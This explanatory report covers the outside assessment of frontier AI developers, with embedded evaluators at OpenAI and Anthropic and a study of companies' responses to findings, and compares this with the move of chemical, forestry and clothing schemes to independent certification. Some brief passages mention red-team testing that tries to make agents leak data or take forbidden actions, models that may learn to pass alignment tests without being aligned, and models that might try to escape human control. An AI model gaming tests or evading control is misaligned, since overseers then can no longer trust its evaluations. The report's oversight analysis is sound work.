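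Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can use at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees, read the models' raw reasoning, and ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will report what it asked for and what it got. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

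Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, though the committee will get the complete findings. The public will therefore learn least about unreleased models, which Apollo Research considers a main reason for putting assessors inside companies.

Apollo Research accepted a different restriction, on publishing what staff say in conversation. If an employee mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the team establishes it independently, such as from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, the team can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

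The table puts the two arrangements through the five questions.

| | METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Four assessors at OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes and can change the rule** | There is no outside rule; METR forms its own judgement | There is no outside rule; OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope |
| **Checks** | Six METR employees with employee-like access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, with access limited to their scope |
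| **Chooses and pays the checker** | Anthropic chooses; evaluators should hold no equity in it | OpenAI chooses, and approves Transluce's individual staff; Transluce takes no payment |
| **Published** | METR's results, with redactions but no veto | Assessors' reports, with redactions and possible delays; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
| **After a failure** | No set consequence | Transluce's full findings go to a board committee; no set consequence |

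Critics say OpenAI's pilot falls short of what Sam Altman promised. On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access, Altman pledged the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

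OpenAI let these groups in voluntarily, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, and he considers the assessors credible and their questions valuable. Starting with a narrow scope is a reasonable way to find out whether outsiders can handle secrets. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but OpenAI will also decide whether that second round is any wider.

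Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic has likened METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both have desks and badges at the company they examine, but a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to make changes, while METR's employees can only write a report.

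### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The best available count suggests that they seldom do so in public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

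The researchers then kept only the 211 findings that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard according to developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

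The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. They could document some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

These figures count only public, attributed responses. If an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards and the company quietly trains the model to resist it, the finding still counts as unanswered. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet, because announcing the fix can reveal the weakness. If companies had secretly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as unanswered, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent, but the study's figure would still be 14 percent. Judgements about what counts as significant or proportionate could also move the result in either direction, and a documented response may not have worked.

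Even so, 25 documented responses in more than three years is a poor record for a system that depends on publicity. The Belfer Center compares evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes.

### The certificates that exist

AI companies can already get certificates from outsiders. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to have a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and keep improving. An accredited certifier checks whether the organisation does these things.

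Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. This is genuine third-party certification, because an accredited certifier assesses the company against an outside standard with a pass mark, and the company can lose the certificate. But ISO/IEC 42001 is a systems-based standard, like the ISO 14000 series. It sets no limit on how dangerous a released model can be, so the auditor does not decide whether a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon is too dangerous to release.

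Auditors for such standards don't usually specialize in frontier models either. Homewood and colleagues note that firms auditing against ISO 42001 mostly know about downstream applications, the products that other companies build on a model. Anthropic also has a certificate for ISO 27001, which covers information security. That standard is relevant to the theft of a model's weights, but not to what the model might do by itself.

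AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, such as those that answer customers' questions and issue refunds. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, introduced it in 2025. An auditor examines the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make its agent leak data, invent facts or take actions it should not. This is closer to a performance test than ISO/IEC 42001 is. A company buying a customer-service agent would learn something useful from the certificate.

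AIUC-1 includes safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and other catastrophic harm, but the certificate covers a product in use. It does not cover what the underlying model could do with the safeguards removed, or what a more capable model might do inside the developer's own network months before any customer uses it. The developer makes its biggest decisions before release, when it chooses whether to continue a training run and whether to let its own staff use the resulting model.

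### What a frontier certificate would need

An outside standard is the hardest thing to supply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on them. Cotra would rather companies published their evidence so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards from there.

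She is probably right about loss of control. Her case is weaker for misuse, because testers can measure how many hours a skilled team needs to defeat a safeguard. A standard could require a safeguard to withstand such a team for, say, 200 hours. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but anyone could check it. Security is easier still to certify, since auditors have decades of practice. A first certificate might therefore cover protection against theft and misuse but leave out misaligned models. Its makers would have to state that limit prominently, or buyers would assume it covered safety in general.

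Certification also requires someone to approve the certifier. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has written that independent evaluations presented as audits will require criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Evaluators have begun to write some criteria for auditors. Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. This should make assessments easier to compare, but nobody accredits the assessors of frontier developers.

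A certifier would also have to choose between pass and fail. METR's mixed verdict on Anthropic's summer models, that the risk was low but a threshold had plausibly been crossed, is more useful to a reader who wants to understand the risk. Because models keep changing, a certificate for one checkpoint might also soon be out of date. Certifying the process that produces the models would avoid this, but it would be a move back towards a management standard.

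Finally, failing an assessment must have consequences. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could promise in advance to delay certain steps, such as a release or a training run, until it had fixed the most important failings. But they note that the company might first want to decide which findings it agreed with, which could let it avoid the delay. A forest certifier decides for itself which findings stand and can withdraw its label, whereas the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have no label to withdraw.

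## Which voluntary schemes have moved from self-policing to independent certification?

Other industries have adopted outside checks after years of checking themselves. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the US Sustainable Forestry Initiative both began as trade association codes and later added independent auditors. In clothing, brands that had policed their own codes joined the Fair Labor Association, which sends monitors into their suppliers' factories. The changes took between 11 and 17 years, and the checking generally changed more than the rules did. These three are among the best-known cases, so they don't show how common such changes are, and many other schemes stayed as they were.

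### Three meanings of "moving up"

People use "moving up" for three different changes:

- **Reform:** one scheme changes its own form. A timber association that used to take its members' word for the width of their strips starts to require a visit from an accredited certifier.
- **Switching:** a firm joins a stricter scheme. The timber company leaves the association's scheme and applies to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), though neither scheme has changed.
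- **General tightening:** the typical scheme in an industry becomes stricter, because old schemes reform, weak ones close or new ones start out stricter.

A scheme and its members don't always move to independent certification together. Suppose that 100 companies belong to the association's scheme and 60 of them leave when it makes certification compulsory. The scheme has reformed, but most of the companies that once promised to protect streams now promise nothing. If the ten most careful members switch to the FSC instead, their forests are better checked, but the association's remaining members are less careful on average.

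### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Except for those who lived within a few miles of a plant, people did not distinguish one chemical company from the industry as a whole, so a competitor's carelessness could damage a careful company's reputation. Jennifer Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that citizens and governments thought untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

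Canada's chemical association conceived Responsible Care in 1984 and introduced it to its members two years later. The American association, now the American Chemistry Council, then made it a condition of membership. Debra Phillips, who managed the American programme, wrote in *Quality Digest* in 2006 that the association adopted it on 31 October 1988, while King and Lenox give the date as October 1989.

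Members had to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices without setting performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but gave no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply with a programme to use less office paper. Each company assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

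#### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested the programme with 1987–1996 data on 3,606 plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the inverse of the amount a company could spill before it had to report the accident. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, which has a 5,000-pound limit. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level they estimated to be normal for its size and branch of the industry.

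Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant in a second model, which in effect compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. Few firms joined or left during the study, so this result was based on little data. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

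Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. A member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction, and readers could not have known that non-members were doing at least as well.

King and Lenox offer two explanations. Companies with poor records were more eager to join because they had the most to gain from membership, and members could let their efforts slacken because nobody checked. A code can then work as a "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

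Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account better for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They looked for influences on a company's decision that would not directly affect the plant being studied. Their working paper gives the example of a company such as Dow, which might join because of local pressure on its New Jersey plant. That pressure would not by itself change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

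They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. This is a large effect in an industry where pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no reduction on average and, in some tests, a rise of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution for a given size of plant. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version found that the programme made the average member's plants cleaner.

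The uncertified code did better on safety than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A different method gave only 0.66 accidents, or about 15 percent from the same starting point. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

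#### From peer review to compulsory certification

In the 1990s the association added voluntary peer reviews of members' management systems, and more than 60 percent of members took part. In 2002 its board voted to require outside certification. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

Phillips gives several reasons for the vote. Progress had levelled off in some areas, the programme fitted poorly with how companies ran their businesses, and outsiders who gave it little credit were calling for independent oversight. The law had also caught up with the programme. In 1988, 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond what regulations required, but by 2002 only 25 percent did.

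Some members also had to show their customers that they met ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and didn't want two sets of auditors. The association therefore offered a combined version, which added 27 requirements to ISO 14001 and let a company meet both sets of requirements with one audit.

Many members opposed compulsory certification. They argued that it would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, that nobody had shown management systems improve results, and that the industry could not easily afford more audits during a downturn. The supporters prevailed, but the objection about results turned out to be a good one.

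King, citing a federal government report, says his research with Lenox played a direct role in the change. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry resisted the findings at first, then brought in outside verification and a way to discipline members. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) partly supports this account, reporting that an association official answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. But Phillips does not mention the research among the reasons for the vote, and King and Lenox noted in their paper that the programme was already moving towards outside verification. The research probably strengthened the case for a change that some members already wanted. The attacks of 11 September 2001 added another reason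 for outside checks, because chemical plants were obvious targets.

#### What the certificate covers

The American Chemistry Council still owns the standard. Its *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) requires a company to set goals and targets but lets the company choose them and decide what to measure. An auditor would check that a plant had a target for reducing a solvent, someone responsible for it and records of progress, but would have no common limit on solvent emissions to check the plant against.

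According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, auditing firms must meet the association's criteria, and a national accreditation body monitors them. A company that fails to fulfil its audit obligations faces the association's governance process. According to *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council*, a page by the member company Kuraray, members need to certify only 30 percent of their US sites, including their headquarters. Responsible Care is therefore a second-party standard with third-party certification. The 2002 reform also required companies to report their performance to the association, which would publish figures for each company, giving outsiders some information in addition to the certificate.

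Certification does not seem to have reduced pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after 2005, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities over almost the same period, found no significant effect on accidents either.

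Some companies may have started to improve when the board voted in 2002, in which case both studies would have counted part of the benefit as happening before certification. But a large effect of the audits themselves should have been visible by 2010. King's account is more hopeful and cites research showing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste, but he and his colleagues published that research in 2005, too early to measure the effect of compulsory certification. The results were most likely disappointing because the auditors checked whether companies had a system for managing pollution, not how much they polluted.

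Responsible Care is a clear case of a move to independent certification, but only in the United States. In 2006, associations in 52 countries ran versions of the programme, and Phillips writes that the American one was the first of its type to adopt third-party certification of management systems.

### The Sustainable Forestry Initiative

The American timber industry faced a rival scheme, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which used outside certifiers from the start. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, trace forest certification to the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, where governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Leading environmental groups then turned to labels and backed the FSC, which began in 1993. A producer that passed an on-the-ground check could put the FSC label on its wood (Forest History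 Society, *Forest Management Certification*, 2016).

The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade association, responded with a code of its own, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. At first it argued that a company's commitment to meet the code should be enough. It gave up control gradually:

- In 1994 the association adopted the code, and members reported to it on their own compliance.
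- In 1998 it introduced voluntary verification, which allowed members to hire outside auditors if they wished.
- In 2000 it set up a separate Sustainable Forestry Board to manage the standard, with members from outside the industry. The board became a separate legal body in 2002.
- In 2007 the whole programme left the association and became an independent non-profit. Its board now gives equal shares of the seats to economic, environmental and social interests.

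All of the programme's certifications now require independent audits, according to an encyclopedia article, *Sustainable Forestry Initiative*.

Much of the pressure for independent certification came from retailers. Mayer and Gereffi write that Home Depot and Lowe's, the two largest American home improvement chains, recognised the FSC's standards in the mid-1990s and that their major suppliers then adopted them. In August 1999, after a campaign by the Rainforest Action Network, Home Depot made its best-known promise, to give preference to FSC wood. A sawmill that sold to these chains had to either join the FSC or persuade them that the industry's label was just as good. Persuading them was much easier if the industry's scheme also had outside auditors and a board that the industry did not control.

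*Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) describes this as a competition for legitimacy between the FSC and schemes sponsored by industry or landowners in the United States, British Columbia, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Neither side could order a company to join, so each had to offer something that companies, buyers and environmental groups would accept.

Vollmer (2010), in *Surveying the Landscape*, cites the book for the finding that the search for legitimacy pushed the FSC and its competitors to change their rules both "upward and downward". The industry's scheme moved closer to the FSC by bringing in outsiders. The FSC needed more companies to join, so it began allowing a version of its label on products that mix certified wood with other material. This made the label more practical for a paper mill that buys from hundreds of landowners, but customers could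 no longer assume that all the wood came from certified forests.

The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* calls the two American programmes "very similar in many regards" and notes that both balance environmental, social and economic interests. They differed much more in 1994, when one used outside certifiers and the other relied on its members to report their own compliance.

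It is less clear how much stricter the industry's rules became. Successive versions added more detailed requirements, which gave auditors more to check, but some of the main limits barely changed. Since the 1990s, the rules have limited the average size of a company's clear-cuts (areas where it fells nearly all the trees) to 120 acres. A company could therefore make one cut of 300 acres and nine of 100 acres and still comply. An independent audit makes the company's figures more likely to be right, but it is no evidence that a 300-acre clear-cut is harmless.

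Some certificates also cover less than a buyer might expect. The programme has a separate standard for companies that buy wood from uncertified land. It has 29 performance measures and 59 indicators for responsible buying, but a mill can pass without any of its suppliers' forests being certified.

In 2009 the campaign group ForestEthics complained to US authorities that the programme still depended on the timber companies and was misleading the public about its independence. Companies do pay for much of the programme, and they choose and pay their certifiers. Companies certified under the FSC also choose and pay their certifiers, so this arrangement alone does not make the industry's scheme the weaker of the two.

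The Sustainable Forestry Initiative is an example of a scheme that reformed, while the suppliers that adopted the FSC's standards are an example of companies switching schemes. Of the three industries, the case for general tightening is also strongest in forestry, because the two largest American schemes both ended up with outside audits.

### The Fair Labor Association

Clothing brands such as Levi Strauss and Nike began with first-party codes. According to Mayer and Gereffi, Levi Strauss used its 1991 code to explain why it would not buy from China when many competitors did. A brand that doesn't own the factories can enforce its code only by threatening to take its orders elsewhere. Mayer and Gereffi cite research showing that a single global brand often accounts for only a small share of a supplier's business. The supplier may then decide that losing the brand is cheaper than complying.

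Two scandals made clothing brands' assurances hard to believe. In 1995, officials found Thai workers held captive in a sewing compound in El Monte, California. The next year, campaigners revealed that children in Honduras had sewn clothes for a line sold under the name of television presenter Kathie Lee Gifford. In August 1996, President Clinton brought together clothing companies, unions, and human rights and consumer groups in the Apparel Industry Partnership.

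The Partnership agreed on a common code in April 1997. The code banned forced and child labour, limited the normal working week to 60 hours including overtime, and required factories to pay the legal minimum or the usual wage in the industry, whichever was higher. In November 1998, some of the participants agreed on a plan for monitoring the factories, but the unions and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of religious investors, refused to sign. They objected that the code did not guarantee a living wage and that the monitoring was too weak. The remaining participants founded the Fair Labor Association in 1999.

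Under the Fair Labor Association's original plan, each company chose and paid its own monitor from among organisations the Association had accredited, so a monitor that found too many problems could lose the contract. In 2000 student activists and their allies, who argued that the Association was too close to the brands, started a rival, the Worker Rights Consortium. It investigated factories that made clothes with university logos and gave companies no seats on its board. Universities could now choose between the two bodies.

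In 2002 the Association changed its monitoring so that its own staff would choose the factories and the monitors. Visits would be unannounced, and the monitors would report to the Association, which would publish the findings and the companies' responses. This was the most important step towards independence, because brands could no longer pick lenient monitors or send them to their best factories.

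However, the monitors visited only about 5 percent of member companies' factories each year. If the Association had chosen factories at random, each would have had about a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of going five years without a visit. The brands continued to inspect most factories themselves.

Companies also kept some control over the Association. They hold a third of the board seats, with the rest divided between universities and civil society groups, and company fees help pay for the monitoring. The Association can accredit a company's programme for enforcing the code, but it does not certify factories or shirts, so a shopper can't tell from a label whether an outsider inspected the factory where a shirt was made. The scheme is therefore independent monitoring with some features of certification.

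The brands accepted a common code in 1997, and most of the changes over the next five years were to how compliance was checked. The code became stricter later. In 2011 the Association revised it to recognise workers' right to pay that covers basic needs and leaves some money over, although it expected companies to work towards this over time.

The brands that joined the Association are an example of switching, and the Association's 2002 changes are an example of reform. There is less evidence of general tightening. Mayer and Gereffi consider private governance fairly robust in clothing compared with other industries, but they find that much clothing production still takes place outside it.

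### The three cases compared

| | Responsible Care (US) | Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Clothing brands and the Fair Labor Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Association code with self-assessment, 1988 or 1989 | Association code with self-reporting, 1994 | Company codes, from 1991 |
| **Main pressures** | Bhopal, public distrust, critical research, stricter law, customers | A rival label, retailers, environmental campaigns | Sweatshop scandals, the White House, student activists and a rival body |
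| **Later steps** | Voluntary peer review in the 1990s; vote for certification in 2002; compulsory from 2005 | Optional outside audits in 1998; separate board in 2000; full separation in 2007 | Partnership in 1996; Association in 1999; Association chooses the monitors from 2002 |
| **Years taken** | About 17 | About 13 | About 11 |
| **Still under industry control** | The standard, each company's targets and the handling of failures | A third of the board; companies choose and pay certifiers | A third of the board; most factory inspections |
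| **What grew stricter** | Mostly the checking | The checking, and the rules to a disputed extent | The checking first, the rule on wages later |
| **Kind of move** | Reform | Reform, some switching, perhaps general tightening | Switching, then reform |

How long each change took depends on which events mark its start and end. The chemical industry's took about 14 years if the 2002 vote counts as the end. In every case the industry accepted outside checks in stages, starting with a weaker version such as peer review, optional audits or monitors the companies could choose.

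### Does competition ratchet standards up?

In 2000, Charles Sabel, Dara O'Rourke and Archon Fung proposed improving working conditions through a process they likened to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Outside monitors would publish comparable information about companies, the public would see which ones did best, and the leaders' practices would gradually become the minimum for everyone else. The sociologist Christine Overdevest applied the idea to forests. In her account, the FSC gave campaigners and buyers a benchmark to compare with the industry's scheme point by point, and the industry then had to defend each difference or remove it.

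The thesis explains the timing of the forestry reforms well. The industry had argued that outside audits were unnecessary, but it introduced them once a rival offered them and large customers cared. The Fair Labor Association's 2002 change fits too, because it came two years after a stricter rival appeared. In both cases, outsiders could easily see who chose the checkers and who sat on the board. Shoppers and retailers have a much harder time comparing two sets of rules on clear-cuts near streams, which may be why the checking changed more than the rules did.

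The chemical industry had no comparable rival label, but its emissions data were public. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required factories to report their emissions. They note that such an investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

Competition can also weaken standards. Participants in a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Standard Development and Implementation* (2010) warned that some schemes may become lax as they try to cover more of the market. They also pointed out that a certification scheme cannot remove the worst performers, who can stay out of it. Vollmer calls competition between labels an inefficient way to improve performance, because schemes spend scarce money on marketing against each other. He estimated that certified products made up less than 10 percent of any market in 2010, 17 years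 after the FSC began.

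## How often do schemes stay where they started, or move back?

Nobody knows how often voluntary schemes move from self-policing to independent certification, because the available datasets do not track changes in how schemes are checked. Surveys of environmental labels find that roughly 60 percent require third-party certification, but some of the best-known labels required it from the start. Some companies have moved the other way, replacing an outside label with their own programme. American nuclear operators have kept a second-party scheme since 1979, and many observers consider it among the most effective examples of self-regulation in any industry.

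### Why case studies mislead

The chemical, timber and clothing schemes described above are famous partly because they changed. Schleifer, Fiorini and Fransen (2019), in *Missing the Bigger Picture*, point out that private standards bodies have multiplied in developing countries while researchers have kept studying the same few programmes. Van der Ven (2015), in *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, finds that most earlier work consists of case studies of one or a few industries, often forestry, clothing or fisheries.

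An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 200 schemes begin by policing themselves. Twenty years later, 100 have closed, 80 still police themselves and 20 have adopted independent certification. Another 60 schemes have opened with independent certification from the start, and all have survived. Researchers have written about only 12 of the original 200, and nine of those 12 adopted independent certification, because researchers are more likely to write about schemes that change than about those that stay the same.

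| Schemes counted (invented numbers) | Total | Now independently certified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that began by policing themselves | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Those of the 200 that survived | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All schemes open today, including new ones | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Those in case studies | 12 | 9 | 75% |

Only the first row shows how likely a self-policed scheme is to move up. Someone who read the case studies would think that most do, and someone who surveyed today's schemes would think that half have, although 60 of the 80 certified schemes never changed. Researchers would need records of the 100 closed schemes to fill in the first row, but little may survive beyond a defunct web page for each.

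A scheme can also disappear from a count without failing. UTZ, a label for coffee, cocoa and tea, merged with the Rainforest Alliance, so FiBL's *VSS data collection*, an annual survey by an organic farming research institute, has no separate figures for it after 2021.

### What the surveys counted

Two surveys asked ecolabel operators how they check compliance, and both drew on the directory now called Ecolabel Index. For *Global Ecolabel Monitor* (2010), World Resources Institute and Big Room contacted 340 labels, starting in November 2009. They could not reach 42 percent, and 113 completed the survey. Of the labels that responded, 92 percent required certification. About two-thirds of those, or roughly 60 percent of all respondents, used a third party.

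*The institutional design of ecolabels* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2020) used data from 2013 and 2014 on 189 labels based in richer countries. It found that 63 percent required third-party certification and another 22 percent required second-party certification. Comparing this 63 percent with the earlier survey's 60 percent doesn't show whether checking became more independent, because the surveys covered different sets of labels. Even among labels in both surveys, changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The paper also included only labels still operating in July 2014, so its sample has the survivor problem by design.

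Darnall and colleagues found that industry associations' labels often have outside checks. Of the 41 labels with industry sponsors, 54 percent (about 22) required third-party certification, compared with 68 percent of labels with independent sponsors and 55 percent of government labels. Some of those 22 may once have relied on their members' word, as Responsible Care did, while others may have used outside certifiers from the start. The true share for industry labels may be lower, because they were under-represented in the sample and the researchers suspect that sponsors with weak rules were less willing to answer.

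Van der Ven tried to cover every transnational environmental labelling body, leaving out companies' in-house labels, and found 123 that were active between August and December 2013. He scored each one against 38 recommended practices, such as publishing its standards, consulting the people they affect and leaving certification to third parties. Scores averaged 0.54 out of 1 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.97.

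In several of van der Ven's statistical models, a scheme's launch year made almost no difference to its score. This is only weak evidence against the idea that schemes generally get stricter with age, since new schemes may have copied practices that older ones took years to adopt. He also found no significant link between a scheme's score and its number of rivals, so forestry, where competition seems to have improved auditing, may be unusual. However, his data describe a single moment and, as he acknowledges, can't show change over time.

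Longer series count how many schemes exist or when they began. OECD's *A Characterisation of Environmental Labelling and Information Schemes* covers 544 schemes introduced between 1970 and 2012. Growth was fastest in the late 1990s and from 2007 to 2010, and may have slowed afterwards. Marx, Depoorter and colleagues (2024), in *Global governance through voluntary sustainability standards*, plot the number of sustainability standards from 1944 to 2024 using Ecolabel Index and the International Trade Centre's Standards Map. They find the number has recently stagnated, probably because the market is saturated and schemes are merging. Their count doesn't separate strict schemes from lax ones, so it can't be used to tell whether schemes have switched to independent certification.

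Other researchers have studied who makes the rules. Jessica Green's *Rethinking Private Authority*, which draws on a century of environmental rule-making, distinguishes cases in which governments delegate work to private bodies from cases in which private bodies write rules and persuade others to adopt them. Delegation has played a small but steady part in environmental treaties over about fifty years, mostly in putting them into practice. Green's *Order out of Chaos* (2013) examines the links between carbon standards and finds that they partly converge on rules made by governments and on a few private ones. But two carbon standards can share a rule for measuring emissions even if one requires an independent audit and the other accepts the company's own figures.

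*Strengthening international regulation through transnational new governance* applies Abbott and Snidal's governance triangle to new and mostly private regulatory bodies. The triangle does not record who checks compliance either.

None of these datasets compares each scheme's original method of checking compliance with its current one, so any percentage for upward moves is a guess. Someone could make this comparison using old editions of Ecolabel Index and archived web pages, but it would have to include the schemes that closed.

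### Schemes that began with outside certification

An industry's typical scheme can become stricter even if no existing scheme reforms. In *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, Abbott, Green and Keohane borrow a theory from research on populations of businesses such as banks and restaurants. It holds that most organisations are too set in their ways to change much, so a population changes mainly because new kinds of organisation enter and old ones close. They do not fully accept this, because they think organisations can also choose new strategies. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative is one that did. But the theory fits two of the most famous certification schemes, which had outside certifiers from the start.

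The first is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Boycotts over deforestation in the 1980s led a group of forestry firms to look for a response, according to research by Tim Bartley that Ha summarises. The Rainforest Alliance, an environmental group, began certifying timber in 1989. Some certifiers were already working when about 130 people from 26 countries met in Toronto in 1993 to found the FSC, so the founders could design it to accredit certifiers.

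The second is the Marine Stewardship Council, which the conservation group WWF and the food company Unilever founded in 1997. Cod stocks off Newfoundland had collapsed a few years earlier, and Unilever, one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish, needed a lasting supply. The founders modelled the Council on the FSC, so outside certifiers were to assess each fishery against its standard. The Council became independent of both founders in 1999. By March 2017, over 300 fisheries in 34 countries had adopted its standards, according to *Certifying China* (Sun, 2022).

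Van der Ven ranked the FSC first and the Marine Stewardship Council third. More generally, schemes that an existing environmental group had started or funded scored higher than others. A scheme's origins may therefore matter as much as later reform, although environmental groups may have chosen to work in industries where strict rules were easier to introduce.

New schemes can also be weaker than the ones they compete with. Indonesia set up a national palm oil standard to compete with the international Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, and Marx and colleagues report that it has gained little recognition abroad because buyers consider it less strict and less credible. In clothing, Marques (2016), in *A Strategic Management Perspective on Transnational Private Regulation*, traces private regulation from 1988 to 2012 and finds that schemes run only by businesses became increasingly dominant.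 They offered companies and governments a single large system to replace the many competing ones that brands and campaigners had created together. A business-led scheme may still hire outside auditors, so this does not prove that checking got worse. But the industry as a whole clearly did not follow the Fair Labor Association's move towards independent monitoring.

### Companies that moved back

Companies can leave outside certification even when the scheme stays the same. Two British examples involve Fairtrade, which sets standards for crops such as cocoa and tea and has an outside certifier check compliance. For many crops, buyers must pay at least a minimum price. They also pay a premium, and the farmers' or workers' organisations decide how to spend it.

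Cadbury's Dairy Milk bar had carried the Fairtrade mark since 2009. In November 2016 Cadbury's owner, Mondelez, announced that it would move the brand from Fairtrade certification to Cocoa Life, its own programme, created in 2012. Its main argument was that Cocoa Life would work at a larger scale, covering the whole British range instead of only some Cadbury chocolate and putting more money into farming communities and protection against climate change. It also said that farmers would be no worse off. Critics replied that a chocolate maker was now setting its own standard for how it treated its suppliers, without Fairtrade's guaranteed terms, and that shoppers would struggle to tell the difference.

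The Fairtrade Foundation, which runs the mark in Britain, defended the change and became a partner in Cocoa Life. Fairtrade's certifier continued to check the flow of cocoa through the programme. Cadbury therefore kept some outside checking but gave up the outside standard, so it no longer had third-party certification in the sense used here.

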